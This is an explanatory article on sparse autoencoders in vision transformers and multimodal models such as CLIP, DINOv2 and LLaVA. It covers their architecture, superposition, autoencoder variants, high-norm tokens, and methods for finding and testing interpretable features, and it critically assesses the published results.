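# Sparse autoencoders in vision transformers and multimodal models

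## What are vision transformers and sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds that activity from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name. They developed the method on language models, where they have found units for the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script and errors in code. They now apply it to models that handle images: vision transformers, which turn a picture into vectors; multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures; and image generators.

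Vision transformers are an obvious place to try sparse autoencoders because they work almost exactly as language models do. They process a sequence of image patches instead of words, but most of the architecture is the same.

### One image through a vision transformer

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which adapted the transformer from language processing with as few changes as possible. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, 224 pixels on each side, the model cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix maps those values to a vector of fixed length, called the patch token. In the "Base" version of the model, this vector also happens to have length 768.

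The model then adds a learned position vector to every patch token. Before training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data that, for example, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The model also places one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image. The photograph is now a sequence of 197 vectors.

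These pass through 12 layers, and each layer does two things. In the attention step, every token computes a set of weights over all the tokens and collects a weighted sum of information from them, so that a patch showing the dog's ear can draw on a patch showing its muzzle. In the second step, a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Its 3,072 hidden units are neurons in the usual sense of the word. With z for the vectors entering a layer and LN for a rescaling step, the layer computes

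```
z′     = z  + Attention(LN(z))
z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))
```

Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector. This running vector, called the residual stream, begins as a description of some pixels and accumulates the output of every layer. At the end, the CLS token's vector summarizes the whole image, and a classifier can work from that vector alone. Sparse autoencoders for vision usually train on the residual stream at a chosen layer.

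### CLIP, DINOv2 and LLaVA

An image encoder is any network that turns an image into vectors in this way, and what it learns depends on how people train it. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for each. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space. For a batch of N pairs there are N × N possible pairings, and training raises the cosine similarity of the N true ones while lowering that of all the others. The batches held 32,768 pairs, hence about a billion pairings each. The trained model can classify images without further training: the user writes "a photo of a tabby cat" and similar captions for the other classes, and the caption whose vector lies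 nearest to the image's vector wins. (Image and text vectors still keep to separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.)

DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images alone. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argued that captions only approximate what is in a picture and may leave out pixel-level detail. They assembled 142 million images and trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the student must match the teacher's output for the CLS token. The training procedure also hides some patches from the student, which must match the teacher's output for those patches. Because its training uses no text, DINOv2 is a useful comparison with CLIP when researchers want to know which features depend on language.

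In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA, a multimodal language model, by connecting CLIP's vision transformer to an existing language model, Vicuna, with a single learned matrix. The matrix converts each patch vector to the size of Vicuna's word vectors, and Vicuna processes these "visual tokens" in the same sequence as the user's question. The team first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the matrix and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout. The later LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, and divides images of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch vectors of length 1,024, which the network expands to length 5,120 in the version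 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The language model receives information about the image only through these 576 vectors, so a change to CLIP's activations can alter what LLaVA writes.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to interpret such a network is to look at which images activate each neuron. This sometimes works, but more often the images have little in common. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

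The first part of the usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated it for neural networks in general. If "dog" has the direction d₁ and "sand" has d₂, an image with both gives an activation vector of the form x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes known counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that every concept is represented this way. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

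The other part is superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a model of the visual world presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. But the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives exponential growth even when a simple linear readout must be able to recover each concept. The drawback is interference, since a concept that is present makes every concept whose direction overlaps with its own look faintly present too. This interference is low because most concepts are absent from most images.

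Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

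Under superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to several concepts. Others may still respond to only one, and Elhage and colleagues found both kinds in their small networks. In the residual stream, rotating every vector and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would, to a first approximation, give the same model with entirely different coordinates. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything, and the meaningful directions have to be found another way.

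### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions from the activations alone. For an activation vector x of length d it has n units, with n usually much larger than d, and it computes

```
encoder:   f(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
decoder:   x̂    = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
loss:      L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ‖f(x)‖₁
```

For each unit, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of x, and the ReLU function sets negative sums to zero. The result is f(x), a list of n activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by that unit's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to make x̂, the rebuilt vector. A feature is a unit together with its activation and direction, and all the directions together form the dictionary.

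The loss has two competing terms. The reconstruction term is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity penalty is the sum of all the activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks, so every active feature adds to the loss. The number of features active on one input is called the L0. The autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

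*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) applies these equations to single patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. The CLIP dictionary has 24,576 features for activations of length 768, an expansion factor of 32. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person finds out what a feature responds to by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

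### A worked example

A two-dimensional example can show the method both succeeding and failing. It has three concepts, whose directions have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.866) and c = (−0.5, −0.866). The encoder weights and the decoder directions both equal a, b and c, and every bias is zero. Before the ReLU, each encoder result is therefore the dot product of the input with one direction.

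| True content | Input x | Dot products with a, b, c | Activations after ReLU | Rebuilt x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | (3, 0) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) |
| 2a + 2b | (1, 1.732) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.866) |
| 3a + 1b | (2.5, 0.866) | 2.5, −0.5, −2 | 2.5, 0, 0 | (2.5, 0) |
| 2a + 2b + 2c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When only concept a is present, the autoencoder recovers it exactly, because the input's overlaps with b and c are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When a and b are present at equal strength, the autoencoder picks the right two features but gives each a strength of 1 instead of 2, so it rebuilds the vector at half its size. This happens because a · b = −0.5, so each concept lowers the other's measured strength by half its own. In the third row, the autoencoder misses the weaker concept. In the last row, the three concepts cancel to a vector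 of zeros, and no method could recover them from that.

Doubling the encoder weights would correct the second row but make the first wrong, turning 3a into 6a. No weights would work for every input. A unit that always returned the strength of a, whatever else was present, would need weights w with w · a = 1, w · b = 0 and w · c = 0. But a + b + c = 0, so the three products must sum to 0, not 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows interference as a table of the overlaps (dot products) between directions. For a, b and c, the table has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. In a space of 768 dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller. If a · b were 0.05, the same encoder would read 2a + 2b as 2.1 of each. Small errors still add up when many concepts are present at once, so the approach depends on sparsity.

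### The main variants

The penalty on the sum of activations also makes the activations systematically too small. Suppose the input is again 3a and the activation s can take any value. The loss is (3 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is therefore 2.5, although the correct value is 3. Several later designs were developed to remove this shrinkage.

TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept only the k largest activations for each input, set the rest to zero and trained on reconstruction error alone. This lets researchers set L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. The OpenAI team also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures,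 as much as 90% of a dictionary was dead, but only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature autoencoder that the team trained on GPT-4 activations with these measures in place.

A fixed k gives every input the same number of features, regardless of its complexity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest activations across n inputs. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. On language-model activations, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. Varying the number of features may also suit images, since a patch of clear sky probably needs fewer than a patch of crowded street.

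JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explained why this improves on a plain ReLU, which lets through weak false positives caused by interference. A ReLU can suppress these only by lowering the bias, which also reduces every true activation. With a threshold, whether a feature is active can be set separately from how strongly it activates. The training loss directly penalises L0, the number of active features. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so the team used an approximate one. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders matched or slightly beat TopK at the same sparsity.

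Matryoshka autoencoders address a different problem. As dictionaries grow, specialised features increasingly take over cases that general features used to cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes a feature for female names in a small dictionary. In a larger one, "Lily" gets its own feature, and the general feature activates only for other female names. Training for sparsity encourages this because representing "Lily" then takes one active feature instead of two. Matryoshka autoencoders counter this by nesting dictionaries of increasing size. The first m₁ features must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full set, and the loss sums the errors. Early features therefore have to stay general, while later ones can specialise. Reconstruction gets slightly worse. The design changes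 only the reconstruction term, so it works with any of the activation functions above.

### From the visual cortex to Claude

The idea of describing data with few active units began with images. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that fitting such a code to patches of natural photographs produces units much like the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex. Makhzani and Frey used a forerunner of the TopK autoencoder to learn image representations in 2013, and Subramanian and colleagues applied the approach to word vectors in 2018.

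Current research on sparse autoencoders began in 2023 with two groups working on language models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic recovered monosemantic features from a one-layer transformer. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues did the same for small models such as Pythia-70M, where one feature represented words that begin with "w". It was unclear whether the method would work in a large model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so the features mostly did not duplicate individual neurons.

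Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated on photographs of the bridge, and other features likewise responded to images of their subjects. This by-product of their work is the result most relevant to vision. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model they studied, accepts images, so the finding shows that a multimodal language model can use the same direction for a thing mentioned in text and for its picture. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens inside an image encoder such as DINOv2, which is trained without text.

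### Three meanings of "it transfers"

At its weakest, the claim that sparse autoencoders work on images as they do on text means only that the autoencoder trains without trouble and finds features, a small number of which can reconstruct each activation well. This is necessary but shows little on its own. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

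A stronger claim is that the features match concepts, meaning each feature should activate only on images that share something a person can name. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity and tested it by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade from 0 to 3 how well each activating passage fitted the feature's proposed description. The passages with the strongest activations scored well. The researchers had more difficulty measuring whether a feature activates every time its concept appears.

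The strongest claim is control, meaning that changing the feature changes the model's output in the way its description predicts. Researchers test this by steering (altering activations while the model runs) or ablation (setting a feature to zero). When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Such tests are necessary because, as Stevens and colleagues argue, a correlation between activations and a concept does not prove that the concept drives the model's behaviour.

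In vision models, a feature can match a concept yet give little control over the model's output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) amplified 12,000 features one at a time in a late layer of CLIP and measured how the model's preferences shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By their measure, 1,322 of the features were steerable, and about 100 of those pushed all the probability onto a single concept. Among the rest, some barely changed the output and others spread their effect over hundreds of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may have no real influence on CLIP's output, may work only in combination with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

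## What changes when the method moves from words to image patches?

The equations of a sparse autoencoder stay the same when researchers move from a language model to CLIP. The new difficulties are choosing which vectors to train on and working out what a feature responds to. In text, a person can look at the word where a feature is most active and read the sentence around it. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels often means nothing on its own, and the CLS token doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

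### Patch tokens or the CLS token

Training on the CLS token gives one vector per image, so each feature describes the image as a whole. Training on patch tokens gives 196 vectors per image when patches are 16 by 16 pixels. ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs that most of this research uses, therefore yields about 250 million training vectors. Researchers can also map where in an image a patch-level feature is active. Many of the vectors are near-duplicates, though, because one patch of sky looks much like the next. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained on only four random patches per image.

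The choice of layer matters more for patches than for words. CLIP computes its image vector from the CLS token alone, so it doesn't use the patch tokens output by its last layer. Features trained on those tokens can show what information the tokens hold, but not how CLIP arrives at its output. In earlier layers, patch tokens still pass information to the CLS token through attention.

A dictionary also depends on its training images. Dogs make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas CLIP was trained on pictures of all kinds. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet will probably have many features for dogs and few for subjects that ImageNet lacks. Joseph and colleagues trained general dictionaries on ImageNet and task-specific ones on photographs of celebrities and pictures of birds pasted onto land or water.

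The first attempts, in 2024, worked with whole images. Hugo Fry trained an autoencoder on the CLS token of a large CLIP model and found about 26 features active per image, many of them easy to name. Gytis Daujotas did similar work on CLIP's image vectors and, according to Joseph and colleagues, used the features to modify an image generator's output.

### How many features does a patch need?

Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches (32 by 32 pixels) and so has only 49 per image. Their autoencoders used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and had 300 to 700 active features per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in published GPT-2 autoencoders. Patches near the centre of the image activated more features than patches at the edge, from the first layer to the last, perhaps because photographers tend to put their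 subject in the middle. The CLS token had few active features in the early layers and many from around layers 6 to 7.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways. But L0 also depends on the penalty weight λ. Their own measurements on the MLP outputs of the same model show how strongly:

| Layer | Penalty λ | Variance explained | Active features, average token | Active features, CLS token |
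|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 89% | 57 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 99% | 598 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 77% | 368 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 98% | 1,841 | 1,285 |

Making the penalty ten times weaker multiplies the number of active features by ten in layer 0 and by five in layer 5. The GPT-2 autoencoders came from a different project with its own settings, so the comparison doesn't control for the penalty or reconstruction quality.

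Comparisons within one dictionary are safer, and the CLS token has fewer active features than the average token in every row. The penalty still affects these comparisons, because it shrinks activations and leaves any concept weaker than λ/2 without an active feature. Short vectors lose more features this way than long ones, and the CLS token has a low norm (length) in layer 0. It also starts out identical for every image, so it contains little for features to describe until attention adds information from the patches.

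Other autoencoders use far fewer active features. Joseph and colleagues fixed the number at 64 with a TopK design, and their autoencoders still explained 68% to 83% of the variance, depending on the layer. Ro and colleagues allowed an average of 30 per patch and explained about 90% of the variance in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 and 82% in the larger ViT-L/14.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, tried to let the data determine how many features are active. Their method compares each token with every concept in the dictionary and applies sparsemax to the scores. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining values add up to one. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.4 and activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The method has no λ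 or k to set, and on CLIP ViT-B/16, again with 49,152 features, an average of 24 were active.

That number also depends partly on the autoencoder, which learns the scale of the scores. If the three scores were ten times larger, only the first would remain. Still, 24 and 30 are both within the range Joseph and colleagues give for GPT-2. The models differ (a patch in ViT-B/32 covers four times the area of one in ViT-B/16), but the 300 to 700 active features probably result more from the penalty than from any basic difference between images and text. A proper test would be to train the same kind of autoencoder on both models and compare L0 at equal reconstruction quality.

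Even reconstruction quality is hard to compare in vision transformers, because a few unusual patches can account for most of the variance.

### High-norm patches and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found high-norm patch tokens, also called outliers, while trying to explain why DINOv2's attention maps were so noisy. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers typically had about ten times the norm of the others. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

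Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained. Models using ordinary patch tokens identified the patch's position in the image 42% of the time, compared with 23% for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for identifying the subject of the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one randomly chosen outlier gave 79% accuracy, compared with 17% for one ordinary patch token. The team concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

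To give the model dedicated space for this, they added a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches, and a single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and shows that researchers can add registers to a finished model without retraining it.

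Outliers are a problem for a sparse autoencoder because its loss counts squared error. If the autoencoder rebuilds all tokens with the same relative error, a token ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the loss. At 2.37% of patches, such tokens would account for about 70% of the loss. Training would then concentrate on tokens that hold little information about their own part of the image. Rescaling every token to the same length would prevent this but discard whatever the length represents.

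The outliers are easy to reconstruct. In CLIP ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues' sparse autoencoder left 2% of the outliers' variance unexplained, compared with 10% for all tokens, and used 13 active features on an outlier instead of 30. A good overall score can therefore hide a poorer fit on the patches that show objects.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on registers and high-norm tokens from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model. Judging by captions that another AI model wrote for the patches that activated the features most, register features corresponded more often to objects and other high-level concepts, while high-norm token features corresponded more often to background and texture. Setting the five most active features to zero reduced the cosine similarity between the model's representations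 and the originals by 48% for registers and 0.3% for high-norm tokens.

Removing the five *least* active register features caused almost the same drop, 47%, so the damage can't depend much on which concepts the team removed. This weakens the evidence that register features matter more. Varma and colleagues think the registers fail as a group once the disturbance is large enough, since replacing one register with its average had almost no effect but replacing two caused a drop of about 50%. Reconstruction error could also be a cause. The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals, so inserting them might have done much of the damage even with every feature intact.

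The small model may also have no true outliers. Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, although Ro and colleagues later worked with high-norm tokens in the Base model, one size below those three. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% in each model. A percentile cutoff always selects some tokens, even where no separate high-norm group exists.

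### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Attention moves information between patches throughout the network, and high-norm tokens are an extreme case of this. By the later layers, the vector at a background patch may contain a lot of information about an object elsewhere in the image. A map of where a feature is active can then highlight the wrong part of the image.

Suppose a feature needs evidence of both spilled pills and a frowning face, and fires when the two strengths add up to more than 1.2. The pill patch has a strength of 1.0 for pills and 0 for the frown, so the feature doesn't fire there. It doesn't fire on the face patch either, for the same reason. A patch of floor has collected 0.8 of each through attention, for a total of 1.6, so the feature fires there.

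The example is modelled on a real feature in CLIP ViT-L/14 that *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) labelled "Despair". The feature was most active on a background patch of floor, but the evidence for it came from spilled pills together with a frowning face, so the most active patch alone would not have explained the label.

Han and colleagues propose mapping each feature's effective receptive field, the input patches that drive its activation. They trace the feature's activation at one token back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer. At each step, a method called AttnLRP divides the activation among the inputs that contributed to it, including those that arrived through attention. This produces a score for every patch of the original image.

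These scores are estimates, so the team tested them by adding patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned much faster when patches were ranked by receptive field than when they were ranked by the feature's own activation, and this held across the layers. AttnLRP also outperformed three other attribution methods. For features that were active on the object they represented, the gain was modest. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because mostly blank images are unlike anything CLIP normally processes, but both rankings were tested on such images.

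The activation map is a fair guide for most features, though the exceptions tend to be the more abstract ones. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their receptive field. Before layer 9, few features were mismatched, and all of those were active only on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the mismatched features included "knight in armour" and "three". The judgements were subjective, and with only 100 features inspected per layer, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

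### Local and whole-image features

Ro and colleagues looked for a way to sort features automatically by what they call information scope, the area over which a feature gathers evidence. A "dog" feature might respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal, and you couldn't tell which from the label. Their test takes two crops of the same image, one shifted diagonally by one patch. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the crops share a grid of 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. They differ only in the position of those patches and in a strip along the edges. A feature that responds to the content of a patch should be active on the same patches in both crops.

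For each feature, the team took the five images that activated it most and scaled its two activation maps to sum to one. They then computed the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. Dividing by the diagonal of the shared grid gives the Contextual Dependency Score:

```
CDS = average over 5 images of  EMD(map 1, map 2) / (13 × √2)
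```

In a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, the image was shifted by one patch on a 23 by 23 grid. One feature's activation moved by about half a patch, for a score of 0.017, while another's moved by more than ten patches, for a score of 0.32.

Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a cutoff for each model between the main group and the rest, and 29% of the features in ViT-B/16 and 15% in ViT-L/14 scored above it. The 15% is close to the 14% that Han and colleagues counted, but the two teams used different definitions and autoencoders, so the match may be a coincidence.

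The high-scoring features are mostly those that make up high-norm tokens, or outliers. In ViT-B/16, their average activation as a group was 83 on outliers and under 2 on other patches. The outliers also tend to appear in different places after the image is shifted by one patch. This fits the idea that the model stores information about the whole image in whichever redundant patch is convenient.

A high score shows only that a feature's location is unstable. The measure can also miss whole-image features. For example, a fog feature that was equally active on every patch would produce the same even map in both crops, score zero, and be classed as local.

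Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting its share from the patch tokens and training new linear classifiers on what remained. The effects were clearest in segmentation, which labels every pixel. For ViT-B/16, removing the low-scoring features lowered the segmentation score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the high-scoring ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0. The same pattern appeared in DINOv2 and two other families of vision transformer. Part of the difference may reflect how much the team removed, since the low-scoring group is larger and accounts for most of the activation on ordinary patches.

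Results for whole-image classification were less consistent. Removing the low-scoring features from ViT-B/16 cut ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%, but in the version of ViT-L/14 for larger images it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. Removing the high-scoring features slightly improved accuracy in all three CLIP models. Evidently, either group alone can support good classification in the larger model. However, the experiment used new classifiers and took the CLIP tokens from the last layer, so it measures what information the patches hold but doesn't show which of that information CLIP uses.

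## What features have been found in image encoders?

Researchers have found features in image encoders for colours, dog breeds, the edges of objects, converging perspective lines, Christmas and car accidents. It is harder to say how common such features are, because most teams look closely at only a few of the tens of thousands in a dictionary. If just 1% of a dictionary with 49,152 features were interpretable, a team would still have about 490 to choose from, more than enough for a paper's figures, so how it picked its examples matters as much as what they are.

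### How researchers find and name a feature

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. They trained PatchSAE, an autoencoder with 49,152 features, on the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens from layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. They then ran ImageNet photographs through CLIP and PatchSAE and, for each feature, kept the images with the highest average activation across the patches. A person looks for what these reference images have in common and names the feature after it.

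The averaging favours images in which the concept fills the frame, so a weak match over a large area can rank above a strong match over a small one. For example, an activation of 5 on two patches gives an average of 0.05, while an activation of 1 on half the patches gives 0.5.

ImageNet's class labels help with the naming. Lim and colleagues borrowed a measure from Hugo Fry, label entropy, which reflects how many classes the reference images come from:

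```
p_c     = activation summed over images of class c / activation summed over all images
entropy = − Σ p_c ln(p_c)
```

If all the reference images show hens, the entropy is 0. If hens supply 80% of the activation and one other class supplies 20%, it is 0.5, and ten classes with equal shares give 2.3. A feature with low entropy usually stands for one kind of object, while one with high entropy may stand for a colour or style that many classes share, or for nothing recognisable. The distance between labels in ImageNet's hierarchy can also help identify a feature, since a dog feature covers many breeds with closely related labels, while a feature for blue covers unrelated ones.

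When the team plotted how often and how strongly each feature was active, most features fell into two large clusters. One held rare, weak features, and the researchers could not make sense of many of those with high entropy. The other held more frequent and stronger features, more of which were interpretable. The statistics cover the whole dictionary, but the paper shows only four example features from different parts of the plot, including one that responds to the word "milk" printed in a picture.

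The last step is to try the feature on new images, as Lim and colleagues did with collections of flowers, pets, food and everyday objects. A feature for hockey and skating was only weakly active on flowers and pets, and its top images there had no clear connection to skating. It was more active on the food photographs, where its top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the person judging the new images already knows the feature's name.

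The results also depend on the layer. For a patch in a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the three most active features in layer 11 represented the bridge itself. The most active features in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape, and those in layer 2 were hard to interpret. That is a single image, but other work on vision models also finds simple patterns in early layers and objects in later ones. Most surveys of features use late layers, so nameable objects probably make up a smaller share of an image encoder's features than these surveys suggest.

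Gytis Daujotas reported in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024) that only 58,000 of the 163,000 features in a dictionary for CLIP's image vectors were active on any image in the dataset. The active features included ones for times of day, emotions, political activity and things that come in pairs.

### Is CLIP more abstract than DINOv2?

Stevens and colleagues used this kind of search to compare CLIP, which learns from captions, with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on the patch tokens of each model. One CLIP feature was active on photographs of car accidents, on crashed planes and on cartoons of crashes. Another responded to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV. A third responded to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not to the Belgian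 flag, which has the same three colours as Germany's.

In DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues found separate features that responded to visual details such as crumpled metal, but no single feature that covered accidents in every style. They suggest that CLIP differs because it is trained on captions and DINOv2 is not. People use the same words for a photograph of a crash and a drawing of one, so training on captions would encourage CLIP to represent the two alike.

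The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of features that the researchers found by browsing. They also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at the resulting features. A few examples can show that CLIP has some abstract features, but not that it has more of them than DINOv2. Showing that DINOv2 has no accident feature is harder still, because it would require checking the whole dictionary, and an autoencoder with other settings might find one. The two models were also trained on different images, so captions aren't the only difference between them.

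Not all of DINOv2's features are low-level. The same team found features for paintings, toilets, beds and cars, and the "car" feature also responded to a van. A fairer comparison would sample features at random from both dictionaries and count how many from each respond to the same thing in photographs, drawings and cartoons.

### What DINOv2's features are used for

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of DINOv2's features. The researchers trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on the Base model with registers. An average of eight features per token explained more than 88% of the variance. The researchers then used a rule to pick out the features that matter for classifying images, segmenting them and estimating depth.

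For each task they used a linear model on top of DINOv2, which makes the contribution of each feature easy to calculate. Suppose the model's score for "rabbit" is the dot product of the activations with a weight vector w. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation zᵢ, then

```
score ≈ Σ zᵢ (dᵢ · w)
importance of feature i = average of zᵢ × (dᵢ · w)
```

Classification used the widest range of DINOv2's features, segmentation used fewer, and depth estimation used the fewest. This difference may have little to do with DINOv2 itself, because a classifier with 1,000 outputs can read from more directions than a depth estimator can.

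Fel and colleagues found that, for a wide range of ImageNet classes, the most important features for classification included an unusual one that was active almost everywhere except on the object. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, it was active on the grass and the sky but not on the rabbit. The feature disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit, so it was not simply a background feature. They call these features "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of learned negation, meaning roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". In their examples of rabbits, foxes and cats, such a feature ranked among the three most important.

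A more ordinary explanation is that attention may give background tokens the information that the image shows a rabbit, while the tokens on the rabbit use other features for its ears and fur. The masking experiment is consistent with both explanations. The ranking also favors these features, because a feature that is active across most of the image has a high average activation. Under either explanation, a heatmap would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on grass and sky.

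In segmentation, the 50 most important features were all active along the outlines of objects, such as animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. This is stronger evidence than a gallery of hand-picked features because the researchers selected these features by rank. However, it does not show how many of the other 31,950 features are as easy to describe.

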